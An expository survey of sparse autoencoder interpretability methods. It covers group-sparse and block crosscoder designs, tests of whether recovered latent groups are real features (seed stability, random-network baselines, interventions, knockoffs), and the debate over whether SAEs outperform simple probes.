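The model CLIP converts images and captions into vectors in a common space, called embeddings, so that an image and its caption have similar embeddings. Despite this similarity, many latents in a sparse autoencoder trained on these embeddings fire only for images or only for text. Researchers call this a split dictionary. The reconstruction loss doesn't prevent the split, because it treats the image and the caption as unrelated inputs.

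Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, address the problem with the group lasso norm, but each group consists of the values of one latent for an image and its caption. If the codes are $z$ and $w$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{i}\sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

Suppose the image activates latent 1 with a value of 1. If the caption activates latent 1 with the same value, the penalty is 1.41. If it activates latent 2 instead, the penalty is 2. This penalty does not tie different latents together within a single code. Kaushik and colleagues also hide the same random set of latents from both codes during training, so that TopK selects from the same candidates for each.

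They prove that a split dictionary is not the only option. Suppose the dot products of *n* image-caption pairs of embeddings all exceed some positive number, and a split dictionary reconstructs every embedding exactly with at most *K* active latents and no negative values. Then a larger dictionary reconstructs them with at most *K* + 1 active latents, and each image's code has a positive dot product with its caption's code. But the larger dictionary has *n* additional atoms, as many as there are pairs, so the theorem does not show that a compact shared dictionary exists.

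The experiments are more informative. Kaushik and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 latents and K = 32 on embeddings from CLIP and from CLAP, a similar model for audio and text. They tested whether an image's code was more similar to the code for the right class name than to those for other classes, and did the same for recordings. The accuracies were:

| Codes | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Music genres | Instruments |
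|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 65.7% | 30.3% | 37.6% | 26.5% |
| Group penalty | 80.8% | 35.4% | 70.5% | 30.3% |
| Group penalty and shared masking | 84.2% | 37.3% | 67.2% | 35.4% |
| Original embeddings | 91.6% | 68.6% | 71.0% | 33.9% |

The group penalty helped in every case, and masking usually added a smaller improvement. But most of the loss on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, remained. More latents fired for both modalities, and fewer were dead.

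These results show that the codes agree better across modalities, which the penalty rewards, but not that each shared latent was already a single feature in the network. A strong penalty could also discourage latents for image details that captions omit. In one application, though, sharing made the latents more useful. Kaushik and colleagues labelled each atom with the phrase whose CLIP embedding was closest to it, then used the atoms to explain a classifier for blonde hair. With the shared dictionary, the main atoms had labels related to blonde hair and to girls and women, which revealed a known bias in the training photographs. The ordinary dictionary's labels were much less relevant.

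### One latent for several layers or models

A crosscoder applies shared use to the layers of a network, or to two different networks. It computes a single code from all their activations and gives each latent a separate atom for each layer or model. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the design in 2024, with the loss

$$\sum_{\ell}\|x^{\ell} - \hat{x}^{\ell}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i} z_i\sum_{\ell}\|d_i^{\ell}\|_2$$

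Here $\ell$ stands for a layer or model, and $d_i^{\ell}$ is the atom of latent *i* in it. If a latent's atom is long in one model and nearly zero in another, the latent mainly describes the first model. Researchers can therefore use a crosscoder to look for features that one model has and the other lacks.

Summing the atoms' lengths means the penalty neither rewards nor penalises sharing a latent between models. Suppose a feature is present in two models with a strength of 1 in each. The penalty is 2 whether one shared latent has two atoms of length 1 or two separate latents have one each. If the penalty instead used the L2 norm of the two atoms together, it would be only 1.41 for the shared latent, so sharing would reduce the loss. With the sum of lengths, the main benefit of sharing is that it frees another latent to represent something else.

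Jerpelea and Ananthram extended the crosscoder to blocks. Their version adds the encoded activations of models A and B, keeps the *k* blocks with the largest norms, and decodes them separately for each model:

$$z = \Pi_k(E^A x^A + E^B x^B), \qquad \hat{x}^A = \sum_g D_g^A z_g, \qquad \hat{x}^B = \sum_g D_g^B z_g$$

Here $E^A$ and $E^B$ are the two encoders. The loss contains only the reconstruction errors, with no penalty on the lengths of the atoms.

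They tested the crosscoder on synthetic data with 64 features shared by models A and B, 32 found only in A and 32 only in B. The crosscoder often put a feature of A and an unrelated feature of B in the same block. For example, a block might have three latents, where the feature of A needs two dimensions and the feature of B needs one. The decoder for A can use the first two latents and give the third an atom of zero, while the decoder for B uses the third and gives the first two atoms of zero. Both features keep their own values, but the block appears to be shared. A single latent can't do this, because its one value would have to give the strength of both features.

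To prevent such merging, Jerpelea and Ananthram used dedicated feature columns, which Thomas Jiralerspong and Trenton Bricken had developed for ordinary crosscoders. Before training, they divided the blocks into a shared pool and private pools for A and B, and fixed the atoms of each private pool at zero in the other model. Merging became much rarer in the synthetic data.

They then trained this version on DINOv3 and CLIP with 8,192 blocks, half of them shared and a quarter reserved for each model. It explained 71 percent of the variance for DINOv3 and 66 percent for CLIP. To check what it had learned, they compared its blocks with those of featurizers trained on each model alone, matching blocks that fired on similar inputs:

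| | DINOv3 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model blocks with a match | 82% | 53% |
| Matches in the shared pool | 26% | 62% |
| Matches in the DINOv3 pool | 73% | 5% |
| Matches in the CLIP pool | 1% | 33% |

Jerpelea and Ananthram leave open whether CLIP's features are largely a subset of DINOv3's or the crosscoder represented CLIP less well. The pools can't distinguish these explanations, because a feature in the DINOv3 pool may also exist in CLIP. When Jerpelea and Ananthram paired blocks from the separately trained featurizers, blocks truly private to one model were rare.

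## How can one tell whether a recovered group is a real feature?

A group penalty produces groups whether or not the network has multi-dimensional features, so finding them proves little. An autoencoder with blocks of three gives every active block three values, and those values always form some cloud of points. Accurate reconstruction is not conclusive either, because Fel and colleagues found that it improves with larger blocks anyway. The evidence has to come from tests that a spurious group would probably fail.

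### One feature or several that occur together?

The irreducibility scores of Engels and colleagues can identify some groups that combine separate features, but they depend on the data as well as the network. Suppose a vision model has one feature for sand and another for brightness, and brightness varies more in photographs with a lot of sand. In general, no rotation makes the two features independent, so they can look like one two-dimensional feature even if the network computes them separately.

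Controlled inputs can break such a link. A researcher could add photographs of beaches at night and of bright scenes without sand, then check whether each value varies freely while the other stays fixed. When weekdays lie on a circle, the two coordinates cannot vary independently, whichever axes are chosen. Jerpelea and Ananthram rendered images that varied in colour, position, orientation, spatial frequency and shape, and found dedicated blocks for each property in vision models. They give no numbers, and a dedicated block may still contain dimensions unrelated to its property.

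### Could clustering find the same group?

If clustering an ordinary autoencoder's latents recovers the same group, the penalty was unnecessary, though the group may still be real. Two common clustering methods fail in different cases. Grouping atoms by direction works for a tiled circle, where neighbouring atoms point in similar directions, but misses a circle that two perpendicular atoms capture perfectly. Grouping latents by how often they fire together finds those two atoms but can also join unrelated features that appear in the same context.

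In the Manifold Zoo, clustering closed much of the gap to the block-sparse autoencoder, but results on real networks are mixed. Bhalla and colleagues found a previously unknown manifold in Llama 3.1 8B by clustering, while Jerpelea and Ananthram tried several clustering methods on vision models "without great success".

A fair comparison also needs an equal budget, which can mean several things. Take an autoencoder with 4,096 blocks of three latents, 16 of them active, that reuses its atoms as the encoder. An ordinary autoencoder with separate encoder and decoder matrices could match it in three ways:

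| Matched on | Ordinary latents | Active latents |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 4,096 | 16 |
| Number of latents | 12,288 | 48 |
| Number of weights | 6,144 | 48 |

The second row is the best test of grouping because the main remaining difference is which latents can fire together. In the other two rows, the ordinary autoencoder has fewer atoms to cluster.

### Does the group return with a new random seed?

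An autoencoder starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. A group that reflects the network should reappear when the seed changes, but single latents often don't. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two autoencoders one to one to maximize average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by atom gave it the same partner, with both similarities at least 0.7.

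By this measure, two autoencoders for Pythia-160M shared only 42 percent of their 32,768 latents, and two for Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent of their 131,000. Even among nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35 percent of the latents in each had no match in any of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, so an interpretable latent may not appear in another run. For example, one responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1.

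Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 and checked how many of them contained a similar atom. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent. They also compared several designs, each with 16,384 latents:

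| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

L1 gave the most reproducible latents and the worst reconstruction. It is also the penalty that rewards splitting one feature into several latents, so a latent that reappears in every run may be only part of a feature. For example, every run could produce seven separate latents for the days of the week instead of a single weekday latent.

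Unstable latents mattered less to the network. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for the unstable latents' lower frequency, but removing the unstable ones still reduced the variance explained much less. However, good reconstruction doesn't guarantee reproducible latents (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*, 2026).

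### Comparing subspaces instead of latents

A test that compares single latents across random seeds can reject a block that every run recovers exactly. Suppose two runs find the same four-dimensional subspace. The first run's four atoms are orthonormal, and each atom in the second run combines them with weights of equal size, such as (½, ½, ½, ½) or (½, −½, ½, −½). Every cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so with a cut-off of 0.7, no latent counts as shared.

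The comparison should therefore use the subspaces. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are the atoms of two blocks, each with *b* perpendicular atoms of length 1, a suitable measure is

$$\frac{1}{b}\|A^\top B\|_F^2$$

which adds up the squares of all the dot products between the two sets and divides by *b*. It equals 1 for identical subspaces, as in the example, and 0 for perpendicular ones. For two random subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space, the average is *b*/*d*, so larger blocks overlap more by chance.

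Gerasimov and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 100 synthetic features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which shared a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though runs agreed on the plane better than chance. In GPT-2, too, the unstable atoms from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another. But that subspace's effective dimension was about 60 percent of the activation space's dimension, which is far too large for one feature, so the result does not show that unstable atoms are fragments of small groups.

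Direct evidence for blocks comes from synthetic data. When Jerpelea and Ananthram compared two seeds, the blocks' activity matched almost one to one, except where a feature had split. They do not report this comparison for a real network.

A dictionary can also be made stable without being made right. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) required each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with a small correction. In practice, they averaged 32,000 cluster centres that summarised the data. On the vision model DINOv2, the average similarity between matched atoms from different runs rose from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while the variance explained stayed at about 89 percent. But in their published pseudocode, each atom starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary. This would make the runs more alike regardless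 of what they learn.

A separate test gives better evidence that the atoms improved. The researchers made collages of four objects and measured how accurately the best single latent detected each kind of object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 81 percent with TopK and 94 percent with the constraint. The constraint applies to individual atoms, so it does not address whether several atoms belong to one feature.

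### Would a random network give the same result?

Another check is to train the autoencoder on a network that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) does this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version used the untrained starting weights, and others used random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. For the main score, a form of automated interpretability, a language model judged from a latent's description whether the right tokens were marked in a passage.

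In many settings, the scores for random networks were similar to those for trained ones, especially in the larger models. The scores fell almost to chance only when the researchers replaced the input with fresh noise at every token. A random network still gives each word a consistent activation, so an autoencoder can find latents for individual words, which are easy to describe. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, whereas in random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

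Stability across seeds distinguished trained models from randomised ones better than description scores did. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that were stable across seeds collapsed when they randomised GPT-2's weights, although descriptions of the latents could still score well.

Both studies examined single latents. For a block, one can check whether the random network also yields a block for the same topic, with its values in the same arrangement. Seven weekdays can lie around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotation and reflection. If the order were random, about three of every 1,000 planes inspected would show the days in the correct order. Twelve months have about 20 million possible orders, so a correct circle of months is much less likely to appear by chance.

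The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. In one version, Heap and colleagues kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. If a weekday circle still appeared in that version, it might come from the embeddings rather than from later layers.

### Does moving inside the group have the predicted effect?

An intervention tests whether the network uses a group. If a group represents the weekdays on a circle of radius 1, rotating the activation by one seventh of a turn should change Monday to Tuesday. The rotation moves the activation a distance of about 0.87. Moving it outward by the same distance should leave the day unchanged, so this is a good control. Removing the group is a weaker test, because it can show that the group matters without showing that the position within it matters.

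The control must match the intervention in size as well as number of dimensions. A random eight-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space contains, on average, only 0.2 percent of an activation's squared length. Removing it changes almost nothing, so nearly any active block would seem important by comparison. Dalili and Mahdavi's steering test of SASA used controls of equal size but did not test movement inside the block.

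Liu and Deng (2026) applied this kind of control to single latents in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*. They used the network's weights to predict which token each latent should make more likely, then removed the latent and measured the change in that token's score. The control was another latent active at the same position, with a contribution of equal size but no coherent set of predicted tokens. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, removing the chosen latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1 for the chosen latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

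This confirms predictions made without looking at any text, but the researchers chose the token to suit the tested latent, so there was little reason to expect the control to affect it. Liu and Deng argue that we can learn what a latent does by intervening on it, whereas descriptions based on activating examples cover only when it fires.

An effect can also depend on the prompt. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for latents in two Gemma 3 models that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They first excluded latents that seemed to follow superficial properties, such as the format of the question or the letter of the correct answer. Changing the remaining latents shifted the models' preferences more than changing random active ones did, and corrected more wrong answers. But the answer rarely changed, and the direction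 of the effect was unstable when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options.

They also applied their exclusion rule to an earlier method for finding such latents, and 95.5 percent of its latents failed. This is less damaging than it seems, because the rule rejects any latent above the 80th percentile on any of four measures. If the measures were unrelated, 59 percent of all latents would fail. The result still supports repeating any intervention with different wording, including interventions on blocks.

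### Scores built for single latents

Automated interpretability scores may underrate groups for at least three reasons. The size of this effect is unknown, because none of the comparisons described here isolates it:

- If we score the latents in a block separately, the result depends on arbitrary axes. One latent might be positive for Sunday, Monday and Tuesday, and a different training run could rotate the axes and produce a different set of days.
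- If we score the whole block using its strongest examples, those examples may all come from one region. Suppose Saturday has a slightly larger norm than the other days. The description would then be "Saturday", which correctly predicts only a seventh of the block's activity if the days are equally common.
- A good description of when the block is active, such as "days of the week", earns no credit for the fact that the block also distinguishes the days.

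A fairer procedure would draw examples from all directions in the block and test whether the description predicts both the block's strength and each example's position within it. Judging groups of images does not entirely solve the problem. For example, in Chang and Krutsylo's test, a block that follows a continuous property could fail because the two images in a pair come from opposite ends of that property's range.

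Other tests are biased towards groups, because a search for the best unit favours larger units even if their latents are unrelated. Comparing a block of three latents with the best three ordinary latents removes much of this bias, provided that the selection rule does not exclude specialised latents. The rule in one of SASA's tests excluded them. Comparing the block with random groups of three latents would also help.

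### How many discoveries are false?

Anyone who searches thousands of latents for a link to some label will find a few by chance. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls for this with knockoffs, a statistical method that compares each latent with an artificial copy:

1. It generates a copy of every latent. The copies have the same correlations with each other and with the other latents as the originals do, but they contain no additional information about the label.
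2. It trains a classifier on the originals and copies together. For each latent, *W* is the size of the original's weight minus the size of the copy's weight.
3. It keeps the latents whose *W* is at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of latents with } W \le -t}{\text{number of latents with } W \ge t} \le q$$

For an irrelevant latent, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The limit *q* is the largest share of false results among the discoveries that the researcher will accept on average.

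Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active latents of an autoencoder for Pythia-70M on 4,096 film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With *q* at 10 percent, the method kept 129 latents, so at most 11 can have had a strongly negative *W*. The guarantee requires copies that imitate the latents accurately, but Enkhbayar generated the copies from a Gaussian distribution, which fits poorly if a latent is often exactly zero.

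He concludes that about 75 percent of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations. The test does not support this, because a latent for cricket can be a real feature without helping to classify film reviews. He also interprets the most negative values of *W* as misleading latents, although irrelevant latents would produce some negative values anyway.

Groups could make such a test more sensitive. The test checks whether a latent adds information about the label beyond the other latents. If several latents represent the same feature, each may add little, and the test can miss them all. Enkhbayar suggests selecting groups first and then testing within them. This would identify groups related to the label, but a group of correlated one-dimensional features could pass as easily as a group that represents a single multi-dimensional feature.

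### The dispute over usefulness

The wider doubt is whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do anything that simpler methods cannot. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* using probes, which are classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Their 113 tasks included recognising front-page headlines and names of basketball players. They compared two sets of probes: one had five ordinary kinds, and the other added a probe that reads up to 128 SAE latents. They chose the probe from each set that did best on validation data, then measured its performance on separate test data.

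With plenty of data from Gemma-2-9B, the second practitioner chose the SAE probe on 14 tasks and did slightly worse on average. The SAE probe gave no meaningful improvement with few examples or unbalanced classes. In direct comparisons, it did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs.

The descriptions of the latents helped explain one failure. The SAE probe for the phrase "living room" used eight latents, one of which responded to objects and materials in scientific experiments. Keeping only the latent for living rooms improved performance on altered test sentences. Such insights are useful, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods could often provide similar insights, such as which of a dataset's labels were wrong.

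Peng and colleagues describe a second comparison, in which Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts. Several simple methods detected the concepts better than SAE latents did, and prompting and fine-tuning steered the model's output towards them more effectively. According to Peng and colleagues, these negative results led Google DeepMind to give SAE research a lower priority in 2025.

They reply that both comparisons concern known concepts, whereas SAEs are better suited to finding unknown ones. In one of their examples, researchers used an SAE to find which properties of headlines predict reader engagement, and it produced more statistically significant hypotheses than other methods. In another, a related sparse method revealed that a language model represented "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the second line of a couplet.

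A discovery method can be useful even if some of its latents are unreliable, because researchers can check a proposed concept without using the latent, for example by labelling the headlines directly. This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of hypotheses, but it also means that their success in this role does not show that each latent is a feature of the network. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge more encouraging recent results for known concepts, so the division between discovering concepts and working with known ones is not absolute.

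### Which doubts could structured sparsity answer?

Structured sparsity could resolve doubts that arise when one feature is split into arbitrary pieces. If training runs with different seeds recover the same subspace with different axes, comparing blocks would remove that disagreement. If a probe needs the position on a circle, one block could provide it, while single latents each provide only part of it. Blocks could also make concepts easier to discover, because a researcher would see related values together instead of having to recognise that dozens of latents belong to one concept.

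Structured sparsity penalties are less likely to reverse the results on known concepts. A code contains only information already in the activation, although it can make some of it easier for a simple classifier to read. Fel and colleagues, for example, classified ImageNet images better from block-sparse codes, but they compared only linear classifiers. A test like Kantamneni and colleagues' would also include stronger probes and choose among them before looking at the test data.

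Grouping alone does not distinguish a trained network from a random one, or a cause of the network's behaviour from something that only accompanies it. Researchers can also still find patterns by chance, because although there are fewer blocks than latents, each block contains infinitely many directions and planes to search. And no grouping of latents can recover a feature that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.
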